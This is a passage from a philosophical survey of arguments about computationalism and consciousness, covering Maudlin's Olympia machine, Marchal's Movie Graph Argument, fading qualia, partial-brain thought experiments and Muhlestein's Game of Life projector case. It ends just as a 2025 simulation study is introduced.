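Replacing the AND gate with a fixed 0 in the two-gate circuit left the trace on one input unchanged, but the circuit no longer performed the computation. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin designs a far larger machine on the same principle and uses it to argue that no computational theory of consciousness can be true.

He asks how little a machine can physically do while still running a program that is enough for an experience. He does not rely on the feeling that cogs and water pipes are the wrong sort of thing to be in pain, since he finds it just as hard to understand how electrical pulses in neurons could produce a toothache.

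### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin works with Turing machines, which have a control unit with a finite number of states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A table lists what to write, where to move and which state to enter next for each combination of state and symbol. Suppose running a certain program on a certain tape is enough for a toothache. Klara is an ordinary machine that runs this program. Maudlin imagines Klara as clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system, but the material doesn't matter. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0.

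Two changes to the tape make the run look simpler without altering the computation. The troughs can stand in any order, as long as Klara has a map of where they are. Two troughs in different places can also replace one, if a pipe joins them so that they fill and empty together. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* (Scurfield 2005), a short retelling of the argument, gives a run that visits cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. Placing the troughs in the order of the visits gives a row of six, with one pipe between the second and fourth and another between the third and fifth. Klara's head now only moves to the right, although the clockwork still does all its calculations to determine each move.

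Olympia starts out as a device that makes these movements without the calculations. An arm carrying a running hose travels along the row. The arm hits a rod that opens the drain of each trough Klara would have emptied, and a barrier keeps water out of each trough Klara would have left empty. A record of Klara's run determines where the rods and barriers go, so the arm leaves every trough as Klara would have. But it would do the same things whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't processing information.

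Maudlin then adds the missing responses. He attaches a float to each trough and latches it at the height the water had when Klara reached that step. The arm releases each latch as it arrives. If the water is at the recorded level, the float stays put. Otherwise, the float rises or falls and pulls a chain attached to a block of wood, which sits between the gears of a complete copy of Klara and holds it at that step. When the block comes out, the copy takes over and the arm stops. For steps numbered 0 to $N$, this takes $N+2$ copies, because one extra copy carries on when the arm reaches the end.

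Olympia counts as being in a given state of the program if a released copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is over the trough where Klara was in that state. By this definition, Olympia goes through the right states on every possible tape. But on the recorded tape, the copies never move, and their gears don't need to touch.

We can build a tiny Olympia from the circuit $y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ XOR } c$. We fix the AND gate's output $g$ at 0 and $y$ at 1, their values in the trace on $(1,0,1)$. We then add three detectors that compare $a$, $b$ and $c$ with 1, 0 and 1, and an intact copy of the circuit that takes over if any of them differs. This machine gives the right output on all 8 input combinations, but on $(1,0,1)$ the intact copy does nothing.

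Finally, Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, without letting it touch anything. If a chain now pulled out the wooden block, the gears would turn slightly and jam against the metal. Olympia can no longer respond to other tapes, but it does exactly what it did before on the recorded tape.

| Machine | What moves on the recorded tape | What would happen on another tape |
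|---|---|---|
| Klara | The clockwork, the head and the water | The right computation |
| The arm alone | The arm, the water | The recorded motions, whatever the data |
| Olympia | The arm, the water, the latches | A copy of Klara would take over |
| Olympia, jammed | The arm, the water, the latches | The copy would jam |

### The conflict

Maudlin's argument has three general premises and three claims about the machine:

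1. *Supervenience*: if two systems go through the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experience over that period, or neither has any.
2. *Sufficiency*: there is a program and a tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has a toothache while it does so.
3. *Non-triviality*: nothing has a toothache unless it is performing a nontrivial computation, which rules out fixed motions that ignore the data.
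4. Olympia with working copies runs the program on the recorded tape.
5. Olympia with jammed copies only makes fixed motions.
6. Both go through the same physical activity on the recorded tape.

Claims 2 and 4 imply that Olympia has a toothache, and claims 3 and 5 imply that jammed Olympia does not. But claims 1 and 6 imply that either both have one or neither does, so at least one of the six claims must be false. Maudlin takes the last three to follow from the construction and regards supervenience as well supported. In his view computationalists need both sufficiency and non-triviality, so he concludes that they are wrong.

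Computationalism as defined here doesn't include the non-triviality premise, but a computationalist who drops it has to allow that an arm pulling plugs in a fixed order could have a toothache. Maudlin thinks this would make the theory absurd, because the complexity of the brain's computation was supposed to matter.

Maudlin's supervenience premise is stronger than the kind most participants accept. Ordinary supervenience on the physical allows any physical difference to matter, and a piece of metal between two gears is a physical difference. Maudlin says that only *activity* matters. His evidence is that experiences happen at definite times, and that stimulating part of the brain produces an experience right away. This shows that activity matters, but the stimulated brain always has its wiring in place, so stimulating it can't show that idle wiring is irrelevant.

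Two other examples support Maudlin better. In a pinball game, removing pins that the ball never comes near doesn't affect the current run, though it changes where the ball would have gone after a different push. And if Olympia's chains slowly rust over many runs, they eventually become so weak that they would snap instead of pulling out the blocks. A computationalist has to say that the toothache stops at that point, although nothing else in the machine changes. Maudlin asks how the system could "know" that the chains had become too weak. That question is no better here than in Zuboff's story, because a relation can matter without any part registering it. But Maudlin still has a stronger case than Zuboff, because Zuboff's scientists cut causal links that were in use, whereas the chains weren't doing anything.

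The argument also applies to brains. Suppose a future brain scanner records every neuron, and two recordings of the same person match exactly. Between the recordings, a synapse that played no part in either episode was cut. The cut changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances, so a computationalist who thinks consciousness depends on all the counterfactuals must allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time.

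Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument does not depend on Putnam's claim that a rock implements every automaton. Maudlin assumes that requiring the right counterfactuals is enough to exclude the rock. So Chalmers's answer to Putnam does not answer Maudlin, whose problem arises from that requirement.

### Did Olympia run the program?

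Barnes denies this in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991). He holds that in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. In Klara, the water level acts through the clockwork to determine the next move. Olympia's arm moves along and fills troughs whatever the water level is, so the input doesn't cause what the arm does.

The water does have some influence, however. In a full trough it holds the float up. Without it, the float would drop, a copy of Klara would start, and the arm would stop. So the arm keeps going partly because the trough is full. Philosophers call this *double prevention*, since the water prevents something that would have stopped the arm, and they disagree about whether it is real causation. Brains often use something similar, when one neuron fires because another has silenced the neuron that was holding it back. Barnes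 can answer that in a brain something changes when the inhibition lifts, whereas Olympia's floats don't move. That seems a reasonable way to distinguish the two cases.

Barnes's reply therefore works against Olympia, but it brings him close to Maudlin, who concludes that a theory of mind must consider active causal connections as well as the program. Barnes counts those connections as part of computation, while Maudlin treats them as an addition to it. Barnes's condition also doesn't tell us whether the experience survives cutting the synapse, because the input drives that brain's activity both before and after the cut.

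An O-machine, or oracle machine, is a Turing machine that can also get answers from a black box in a single step, without working them out. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein argues that a machine that merely reproduces a stored series of changes should be classed with the O-machines, even if it would act like a Turing machine on other inputs. He says we should identify a machine's basic operations by where we can intervene on it. In Klara, changing the result of a single step changes the later steps accordingly. On his view, Olympia does compute, but it has a different architecture, so it is no threat to theories about Turing machines.

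This narrows the sufficiency premise, so that a machine must have the right basic operations as well as go through the right states. The resulting view is still a form of computationalism, but on it experience depends on how a machine gets from state to state. A computationalist who adopts it has to explain how finely to describe the operations, and why a difference at that level should affect an experience such as a toothache.

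Chalmers's implementation condition requires separate parts, but it doesn't obviously exclude Olympia. The troughs are separate parts, and so is a Turing machine's control unit. If someone insists that each neuron in a simulated brain have its own working part, we can give each neuron a small Olympia, made up of a player for the neuron's recorded output, a detector that compares the neuron's inputs with the recorded ones, and the neuron itself as a spare. Barnes's question would then arise again for every neuron.

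### The calculation and the program

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle accepts Maudlin's description of the machine but denies that the premises conflict. She imagines a multiplying machine made of water tanks, in which the water level represents a number. Its users always happen to ask for some number times zero, so it only ever empties tanks. Only some idle equipment makes it a multiplier instead of a machine that always answers zero. She says Maudlin's reasoning would rule out any computational theory of multiplication, which she considers absurd.

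She thinks Maudlin has confused carrying out a particular calculation with running a program. Whether a machine is now calculating $5 \times 0$ depends on what it is physically doing, but whether it is running a multiplication program also depends on what it would do with other numbers. In the same way, having a toothache now depends on present activity, while being a conscious system depends on a range of possible responses.

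The distinction is sound, but the comparison with multiplication doesn't help much with pain. Whether a machine that empties a tank is "really multiplying" depends on how we classify it, and we can let that classification depend on parts it doesn't use. But whether something hurts should be a fact that doesn't depend on how we classify it.

Hardcastle accepts the consequence that the arm alone has the experience, even though it isn't a conscious system. She thereby gives up non-triviality, so she has not shown that the three premises are compatible. She goes further and says that if the wind blew the leaves in her yard into an arrangement that matched her brain state on waking, they would have her experience for a moment.

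If the actual input and output are enough to determine the experience, the program matters little. A machine that multiplies 5 by 0 and a machine that always answers zero would have the same experience, since they give the same output for the same input. The leaves don't even have an input and an output, since they match only a single state.

### Dispositions of the working parts

Klein (2008) had earlier given a more general answer in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*. The paper addresses the worry that computation depends on unused structure while consciousness doesn't. Klein proposes that computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. On this view, a system can run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others.

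In the brain with the cut synapse, every neuron that fires still does so because of its own makeup and the signals it receives. On Klein's account, the brain is still running the same program on this input, although it would go wrong on some others, so the experience can stay the same. On this account, the two Olympias also seem to be alike, because the extra pieces of metal don't change the arm. The arm has no disposition to respond to the troughs, so presumably neither machine is running the toothache program on the recorded tape.

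This handles both the machine and the brain, unlike Barnes's reply. But a disposition is itself a fact about what would happen in other circumstances. A neuron that fires when it receives 50 signals would have stayed silent with 5, and Klein wants that disposition to count even though the neuron received 50. A neuron also contains idle parts. Some of its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane, stay shut during a given firing. Removing one of these channels is like cutting an unused synapse, on a smaller scale.

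If we can remove every unused part, we should also be able to remove the channel, and then the unused parts of the remaining channels. Eventually only a sequence of events is left, which is close to a recording. Klein needs a level where the slicing has to stop because parts at that level must be able to respond in more than one way. The program's basic operations are a natural choice, but different programs for the same brain would have different basic operations.

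### If idle parts count

The remaining option for a computationalist is to reject the supervenience premise and say that the idle copies of Klara help to produce the toothache. A trapeze artist's safety depends on the net even on a night when nobody falls and the net does nothing. Idle parts could similarly help to determine which process is going on, and the experience could depend on that. *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post about Maudlin's paper, makes the central point that the same physical activity need not mean the same computation.

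The question is whether a toothache is more like safety or more like the flight through the air. Maudlin thinks it is plainly an event, complete at the time it happens. He allows that intelligence and understanding look more like standing capacities, but thinks his argument causes trouble there as well. Suppose an Olympia produces sentences by the motion of its arm. If understanding is a standing capacity, the machine would mean what it says only with the metal pieces out, even though it would produce the same sentences in the same way with them in. Anyone who finds this implausible should find the toothache case at least as implausible.

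It is also unclear how much idle machinery the experience needs. In an Olympia with 1,002 copies of Klara, we could jam only the copy for step 500. The machine would then respond correctly to every tape except those that first depart from the record at that step. If the toothache requires every correct response, jamming that one copy ends it. If it requires only most of them, the toothache must either stop at some threshold or weaken gradually as more copies are jammed, and neither would show in the machine's behavior.

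The mailing-list post also says that Olympia is only a short step from a rock with a computer built around it, which seems to count against the post's own side. We define the rock's states to match a recorded run, and the computer takes over if the input is different. If idle parts can make the difference, this arrangement seems to have a toothache while the rock rests and the computer is idle. Maudlin rules this out by requiring that a change of state be a real physical change. A computationalist can adopt the same rule, but then actual activity has to matter too, and they still have to explain why a moving arm is enough activity when a resting rock is not.

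### The Movie Graph Argument

According to Scurfield, Bruno Marchal independently found the same conflict in 1988. The English name of his argument comes from the French *argument du graphe filmé* ("argument of the filmed graph"), which refers to the filming of a network in the argument.

Marchal begins with a student named Alice who has an artificial brain. All its logic gates are broken throughout an oral exam, but by extraordinary luck cosmic rays make each one function at the right time and place. A last ray repairs the brain when the exam ends. Alice passes, and she can tell her mother what she was thinking when she spotted a trap in one of the questions. Marchal asks whether Alice was a zombie during the exam, a being that behaves normally but has no experience.

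The next stage replaces luck with a film, in steps that Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, sets out:

1. A network in a glass plate performs a conscious computation. Its nodes signal to each other with light, and a camera films them.
2. Someone cuts the links between nodes, a few at a time, and projects the film onto the plate so that each node lights up as it did before.
3. When all the links are gone, the plate no longer has any effect on what happens, so we can remove it.
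4. The light shining through the film now has no causal role either, so we can switch it off and let the film run in the dark.
5. Motion is relative, so a film running past a stationary observer is equivalent to an observer running past a stationary film.

If the experience has survived all this, it depends on whether somebody is running past a strip of film, which is absurd. Bruno Marchal (2015), in a mailing-list exchange, says that he and Maudlin have found the same incompatibility between computationalism and materialism. Maudlin leans toward giving up computationalism, while Marchal keeps it and leans toward giving up materialism. On Marchal's view, experience belongs to the computation as an abstract object and does not depend on what any piece of matter does.

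The absurd ending gives us little reason to go that far. A materialist can reject the step in which the film replaces the links, since the nodes then stop affecting one another. Someone who accepts that step can object to a later one, as Bruce Kellett does in the same exchange. He says matter hasn't become redundant, because the film and projector are physical things that now do what the network did. The appeal to relative motion is also weak, because moving a spectator past a film on a table doesn't reproduce the film's motion relative to the projector's lamp and lens.

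Standish thinks the problem lies in the film's origin. The film exists only because the original computation took place, and he thinks the experience belongs to that original run, so playing the film back neither adds a second conscious moment nor changes the first. He admits in the mailing-list exchange that this doesn't cover a matching film that came about by chance, and he doubts that intuition is any guide there.

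He also considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If it is true, Olympia receives the other possible tapes in other branches, and the copies of Klara run there. The working Olympia and the jammed one therefore differ in activity, which removes the formal contradiction. But the toothache in our branch would then depend on events in other branches that have no noticeable effect on ours, which is at least as strange as its depending on an untouched piece of metal.

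Standish doesn't think this rescues materialism, because he expects such a reality to contain every possible human experience. He compares it to a program called the universal dovetailer, which runs all possible programs by switching between them. It does the first step of the first program, then the first step of the second, then the second step of the first, and so on. If computationalism is true and something runs enough of this program, all our experiences occur in it, whatever the hardware is. He infers that the underlying hardware can't explain anything we observe. This inference assumes sufficiency, one of the premises that Maudlin's argument put in doubt.

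### A neuron that does not fire

*Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity* (St Jules, 2022), a forum post that started a debate, poses the problem with a brain instead of a machine. Suppose someone is being tortured, and one of their neurons disappears for a while, during which it would not have fired anyway. The rest of the brain carries on as before. If unused capacities matter to consciousness, removing enough neurons in this way could end the pain while the person went on screaming, which St Jules calls "spooky action from alternate histories".

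The philosopher Derek Shiller, who co-wrote the survey by Campero and colleagues, answers that the neuron's presence is a physical fact like any other. "Not firing is as much a thing a neuron can do as firing," he writes. That is a fair reply to the charge that the effect would be unphysical. St Jules responds that empty space in the neuron's place would have had the same effect on what actually happened, so we still need a reason why the neuron's presence matters.

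Shiller then takes the removal of inactive parts further by imagining a brain in which each neuron comes into existence just in time to receive its signals, affects the next neurons, and vanishes. The person would behave and talk as usual. Shiller doesn't share the intuition that such a brain would be conscious, but St Jules does, as long as each signal really causes the next event. The example keeps the causal connections while removing most of the brain's unused capacities. Some remain, because each neuron must still be able to respond to a signal while it exists. On Klein's account, that ability might be enough for the computation to continue.

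If only actual events matter, though, St Jules worries that events in an ordinary wall could match those in a torture victim's brain. He estimates that the brain has no more than about $10^{14}$ firings per second, whereas a liter of water contains at least $10^{25}$ atoms, about 100 billion times as many. With so many particles exerting forces on one another, a suitable pattern might exist somewhere. Shiller doubts this, because each pattern of brain activity brings about the next, and finding the same thing in a wall would probably require picking out arbitrary collections of particle states. St Jules concedes that he doesn't know which forces could play the part of neural signals. The large number of atoms provides many candidates for the events, but it doesn't show that any of them cause each other in the right order.

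Another participant, who writes as ML, shows that a person can lose the ability to respond without any change inside the brain. Suppose you could predict exactly what someone was going to do, and you hid cameras around the room, connected to a bomb that would go off if the person did anything else. Only the predicted course of action would then be possible, but it is hard to believe that hiding the bomb would make the person unconscious. Someone who thinks unused capacities matter can reply that only the brain's own capacities count, and the brain would still respond normally in another room. This is reasonable for a brain, but it requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and it isn't obvious which side Olympia's idle copies are on.

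IIT goes further than Shiller and predicts that a silent neuron can contribute to an experience if it is merely inactive, but not if something has disabled it. Suppose neuron C fires exactly when neuron A has just fired. If C is working, its silence implies that A was silent too. If we started with even odds on whether A had fired, C's state gives us one bit of information about A. If C is disabled, it is silent whatever A did, so the odds stay even. In IIT, such relations between a part's present state and its possible causes and effects help to make up the experience.

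Proponents of IIT accept that a cortex could support an experience while none of its neurons fired, as long as they were able to fire. Disabling those neurons would end the experience. IIT is therefore incompatible with both Maudlin's supervenience premise and his sufficiency premise.

As with anesthesia, a subject's reports can't test this prediction, because disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway leaves the reports unchanged. If a report did change, the intervention must have altered some neuron's firing, and theories based only on neural activity could explain the result as well as IIT could.

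## Neurons overridden by a recording of themselves

Olympia's spare parts never moved, so jamming them changed nothing that happened. An engineer could also replace active parts, such as firing neurons. As long as each replacement sends the same signals at the same moments as the original, the subject will talk and act as before. Chalmers argues that experience survives this if the replacements respond to incoming signals the way neurons do. Bishop adapted his argument to argue that experience would survive even if the system could no longer respond to anything new. If both are right, a recording can have an experience, and it is hard to see what computation has to do with experience.

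### Working substitutes

Chalmers's argument concerns "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) states the argument carefully before attacking it. Suppose that silicon can't be conscious. While Dave watches a loud, colorful basketball game, an engineer replaces his neurons one by one with silicon chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons would have. When no neurons are left, the result is Robot, which has the same functional organization as Dave but, by assumption, no experience. The question is what happened to Dave's experience during the replacement.

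The experience might have vanished all at once, in which case replacing a single neuron ended an entire vivid experience, although replacing the previous one had no effect. Chalmers thinks this would be a brute discontinuity unlike any other in the laws of nature, at an arbitrary point in the series.

Otherwise, the experience must have faded. Joe, who is halfway along the series, sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and hears a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. But Joe's chips do what Dave's neurons did, so Joe says that the uniforms are bright red. If beliefs are determined by how the brain functions, he believes it too. Joe is rational and his brain works properly, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and has no way to find out. Chalmers finds this as hard to accept as the sudden loss, and concludes that Robot is conscious. He argues separately, using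 "dancing qualia", that Robot's experience would also have the same character as Dave's.

The fading qualia argument shows only that consciousness would survive if a chip could do everything a neuron does, not that such a chip is possible. It also leaves room for a single neuron to make a difference, and Chalmers allows that losing one might turn a very faint experience into none. The argument mainly relies on the claim that rational people aren't badly wrong about their own experiences, which Chalmers presents as a regularity we observe. People with Anton syndrome, who have gone blind through brain damage but insist that they can see, are an apparent exception. But their brains are damaged and they bump into things, whereas Joe's brain works normally and he responds normally to his surroundings.

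The philosopher Ned Block replies that if Joe's introspection gives false answers, it is misfiring, even though every chip does its job. Saying that nothing is wrong with Joe because he functions like Dave assumes that only function matters, which is the point in dispute. This reply seems right to defenders of biology and should worry everyone else, because without the claim that Joe's introspection works properly, his fading experience is odd but not absurd.

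### Parts that only play back

Bishop starts from a toy machine that Alan Turing described. Its wheel has three positions and turns to the next one every second unless someone puts the brake on.

| | From position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake off | to 2 | to 3 | to 1 |
| Brake on | stays at 1 | stays at 2 | stays at 3 |

If the brake is off throughout, the wheel goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and so on, and three of the six rules are never used. We can delete them one at a time without affecting the run. Once all three are gone, the wheel can only repeat this cycle and could not have stopped.

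Bishop does the same to a robot whose program copies the fine-grained organization of something conscious. The robot looks at a red square and keeps reporting its color. An engineer deletes, one at a time, the program's branches that the robot doesn't take on this input, until only one fixed sequence of steps remains. If the original robot has a bright red experience and the final one has none, some robot in the series must be the first whose experience isn't bright red. It differs from the robot before it only in lacking steps that neither of them takes. Bishop finds it implausible that this difference would change the experience, so he concludes that the final robot has the same experience as the original. Since Putnam's method can match a fixed sequence of steps to the states of any rock, Bishop takes this as a refutation of computationalism.

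Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* (2009) retells the story with components instead of rules. An engineer replaces each component of an artificial brain with a dummy that goes through a predetermined sequence of states. This version is easier to compare with Chalmers's argument, but it differs from Bishop's, in which each step still triggers the next, though it could no longer trigger anything else. A dummy's states don't depend on its neighbors, so installing one also cuts causal links that the brain was using.

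| | Silicon chips | Playback dummies |
|---|---|---|
| How the replacement produces its output | From the signals it receives | From a recording |
| Signals sent on the recorded input | The same as before | The same as before |
| What the subject says on that input | The same as before | The same as before |
| What happens on a different input | The right response | The recording carries on |
| What the engineer ends up with | A machine that performs the original computation | A replay |

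A computationalist wants to say that experience survives when chips replace neurons but not when dummies do. This is consistent, because a computation depends on how its parts respond to one another, and the dummies don't respond. But a subject whose brain is half dummies sounds just like Joe, so the reason it was absurd to think Joe's experience had faded should apply to this subject too.

Chalmers replies to Bishop on his own website that removing the unused possibilities gradually turns the robot into a "wind-up" system, which plausibly destroys its beliefs along with its experience. The original argument depends on a subject who keeps his beliefs while his experience fades, and who is therefore wrong about what he experiences. That doesn't happen if the beliefs and the experience go together.

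Bishop had tried to block this kind of reply with the example of a robot whose damaged camera link leaves a picture of a red square permanently in its image memory. The robot reports a red square whatever is in front of it, but Bishop argues that the damage surely hasn't made it unconscious. Chalmers agrees and says the robot has only gone blind. Its internal processes can still respond in many ways, like those of the blind and paralyzed people in his earlier example. A humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states would have no such processes, and Chalmers finds it most plausible that it wouldn't be conscious.

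That is a good answer to the camera example, which cuts a link only at the edge of the system. But Bishop's series goes on to cut links further in, and Chalmers still has to explain why abilities that the robot isn't using should affect what it feels. He replies that it's hard to see how *any* physical property can affect consciousness. In his view, laws of nature connect the two, and those laws could involve what a system is disposed to do as easily as what it does. This removes an objection but gives no reason to think that the laws do involve dispositions.

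Bishop's series and Maudlin's machine raise the same dilemma for computationalists, which the philosopher Gary Bartlett describes in the title of a 2012 paper as being "between a rock and a hard place". They must either require a computation to be sensitive to its input, which seems to make experience depend on more than what physically happens, or drop that requirement and accept that rocks compute. Bartlett argues that Klein's appeal to the dispositions of the working parts does not resolve the dilemma.

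Mallah finds two gaps in Chalmers's reply. An engineer could start with the visual areas and leave alone the parts of the brain that form beliefs about experience. Those parts would respond normally to the signals they received, so the subject would still believe she saw bright red. Then either the dummies support a visual experience or she is wrong about her own mind, a mistake that Chalmers said was implausible.

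The other gap is that Chalmers's opponents can copy his reply. Someone who thinks that silicon can't be conscious may also think that it can't have beliefs. On this view, Joe's beliefs disappear along with his experience as the chips go in, so he isn't wrong about anything. Chalmers can answer that the chips preserve beliefs because beliefs depend on function. But the fading qualia argument gives his opponent no reason to accept that account of belief.

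### A brain with parts missing

Mallah thinks the dummies are a distraction and proposes removing parts of the brain instead. At the edge of each gap, a device supplies the signals the missing part would have sent, so the rest of the brain works exactly as before. The engineer then removes more and more until nothing is left.

The experience can't remain unchanged throughout, since in the end there is no brain. Mallah also thinks it implausible that it would disappear all at once. So it must shrink, and the brain can't notice this, because everything that could notice it is either working normally or gone. He illustrates this with mental arithmetic. An intact brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and observes that it didn't need to carry the one. If we remove the part that handled the right-hand digits and imitate its signals, the remaining brain knows that 2-something plus 4-something is 6-something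 and that it didn't need to carry the one. It believes it has added two two-digit numbers, but it knows nothing about 3 plus 5 making 8.

The partial brain is right about the left-hand digits and wrong only about what is missing. Similarly, a brain that had lost its visual system, but still received the signals that system would have sent, would believe that it could see. Unlike Joe, whose bright red has turned into pink, the partial brain has lost some of its experience and kept the rest unchanged. Mallah allows that the remaining consciousness might also become fuzzier, but his argument doesn't need it to.

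Mallah concludes that a brain full of dummies is equivalent to a brain with holes in it, so a computationalist can say that experience shrinks gradually as dummies are added. That equivalence is the weak point, because a dummy sends the same signals at the same times as the part it replaced, and an empty space doesn't. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the pattern of activity will say that dummies preserve the pattern and holes interrupt it. Mallah has shown that experience *could* decline without the subject noticing, which is enough to undermine Bishop's argument, but he hasn't shown that dummies contribute nothing to experience.

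Mallah points out that his answer also helps people who think only biological tissue is conscious, since they can now say that Dave's experience shrinks part by part as the chips replace his neurons. This doesn't bother him, because he believes on other grounds that experience is a matter of function and regards the fading qualia argument mainly as a useful way to win over dualists.

### Less and less clearly a brain

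Mogensen defends the biological view with a different argument. Suppose Dave's experience just is a certain pattern of *brain* activity. As the chips go in, the overall pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is happening in a brain. He compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue on the pedestal, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else.

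Joe's situation is similar. It is indeterminate whether he has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely doesn't have any other experience, such as one of pink uniforms. So it is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all, and he isn't a conscious person who is wrong about what he feels. We have no experience of such cases from which to judge what he should be able to notice.

On one theory of vagueness, a statement about a borderline case can be partly true, depending on how many reasonable ways of drawing the line make it true. Suppose a brain has 100 neurons, and we could reasonably stop calling it a brain after anywhere from 30 to 70 of them are replaced with chips. With 20 chips, it is a brain on every reasonable way of drawing the line. With 50, it is a brain on about half of them, and with 80, on none. If Dave's experience is brain activity, the claim that the subject has it gradually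 goes from true to false as chips are added, and we can't truly say of any particular chip that it ended the experience.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has an exact boundary that we can't discover. For them, one chip does end the experience. Mogensen says that this isn't as strange as it sounds. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. An experience could likewise go on representing bright red until whatever carries it stops working.

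He is less impressed by a mathematical defense of sudden loss from Sebastián and Martínez. They imagine that the vividness $H$ of an experience obeys

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

where $L$ tracks the number of active neurons. Vividness can settle at zero, or at the positive value given by

$$H^2 = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4L}}{2}.$$

As $L$ falls toward $-\tfrac14$, the positive value of $H$ declines smoothly to about 0.71. Below $-\tfrac14$ there is no positive value, and $H$ drops to zero. So a tiny change in $L$ can end a fairly vivid experience. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows this equation, and that $H$ still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down.

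The order of replacement causes more trouble for Mogensen. If the engineer begins with all the neurons that handle vision, we would expect Joe to lose his sight without noticing, but keep his hearing. To avoid this, Mogensen adopts *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the untouched neurons for hearing can't produce an experience of the crowd by themselves. Joe has all of Dave's experience or none of it, or it is indeterminate which. People who are blind from brain damage are different, because their overall pattern of brain activity doesn't contain the visual information.

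This is nearly the opposite of Mallah's picture, on which each part of the brain keeps its own share of the experience when other parts are lost. The two views differ on what it would be like to have chips or dummies for visual areas, and we couldn't learn from the subject's reports which is right. Either view is enough to resist Chalmers, who accepts holism with some caveats. If he instead accepted that visual areas can produce experiences on their own, he would have to allow for experiences that people can't report, which would undermine his claim about introspection.

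A computationalist could use Mogensen's method on the dummies. Whether a system still performs a given computation when half its parts are dummies may be as vague as whether a half-silicon object is a brain. If experience belongs to the whole computation, then replacing the visual areas first doesn't leave a subject who is definitely conscious but wrong about seeing. This would close the gap that Mallah found in Chalmers's reply. But the computationalist could then no longer use fading qualia against people who think that consciousness requires neurons, because they could make the same defense. A computationalist can still hold that consciousness survives replacement by chips but not by dummies, but the reason has to come from computationalism itself.

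### Cells lit from two sources

In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (2013), Muhlestein describes a machine whose parts, unlike a dummy, can compute and play back a recording at the same time. The machine runs Woody, an emulation of a human brain, on a huge grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in the grid is on or off. At the next tick, it will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on, unchanged if exactly two are, and off otherwise. A large enough grid following these rules can run any program. Each cell has a light that shows its state, detectors for its neighbors' lights, and a logic unit that applies the rules.

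The experimenters give Woody the smell of roses and ask whether he is conscious and can smell anything. He says that he is, and that he smells a lovely rose. Any random numbers Woody uses come from a stored table, so he will do exactly the same thing from the same starting point. The experimenters film the grid, reset it, and run it again while projecting the film onto it.

The projector lights up only cells that would be on anyway, and every logic unit computes its next state as before. But some of the projector's light scatters into the neighboring cells' detectors, so a cell that is on in the film can no longer signal "off". With any other input, the pattern would soon become garbled. The projector has removed Woody's counterfactual sensitivity without interfering with his computation on this run.

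Muhlestein then adds a device that compares the input with the original and switches the projector off if they differ. Woody can again respond correctly to any input. If his experience depends on this ability, it disappeared when the projector came on and returned when the device was installed, even though the device never switched the projector off. Muhlestein next replaces the device with a promise by the experimenters to turn off the projector before changing the input. On the same assumption, how conscious Woody is now depends on how reliably they keep their promises.

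To answer the objection that the extra light makes a physical difference, Muhlestein adjusts the lamps so that the total stays the same. For example, if a detector needs 1 unit of light, a cell gives off 4 units when it is alone, and the cell and the projector give 2 each when both are on. Muhlestein also suggests varying the shares, and we can do this across the whole grid while keeping the total at 4.

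| Projector's share | Cell's share | What the neighbors can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | More than 3 | Whether the cell itself is on or off |
| From 1 to 3 | From 3 to 1 | A cell that is on in the film always looks on, and the others still show their own state |
| More than 3 | Less than 1 | Only what is in the film |

On the recorded input, every detector receives the same light wherever we set the shares. But if experience requires the correct response to every input, Woody loses it as the projector's share goes from 0.99 to 1.01. If experience depends only on what actually causes what, the clear cases are below 1, where the neighbor needs the cell's light to respond, and above 3, where the film alone makes it respond. Between 1 and 3, either the cell's light or the film's light would have been enough by itself. There is then no clear answer to which one makes the neighbor respond,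 just as there is none to which bullet kills a man when two hit him at once and either would have killed him.

Muhlestein also suggests projecting the film onto only a few of the cells, or cutting the power to some and letting the film signal in their place. The proportion of cells overridden or replaced by the recording could then be anything from none to all.

Muhlestein concludes that computationalism is wrong, because anyone who says that the projector ends Woody's experience must explain how the system could detect that its sensitivity is missing, and anyone who says that it doesn't must also attribute experience to Olympia's arm and Putnam's rock. But demanding that the system detect the loss is the same mistake as asking how Zuboff's neuron would know that it was alone. One could also take a position in between, that the experience requires each state to cause the next in the right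 way but doesn't require the ability to do anything else. Woody would meet this requirement under the projector, at least while the light from his own cells causes each new state, and the rock would not.

### A clamp with nothing to do

The neuroscientists behind the scattering experiment supposed that replaying a recording into a brain would override the signals between its neurons. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) use a simulation to show that a replay can also work without overriding anything.

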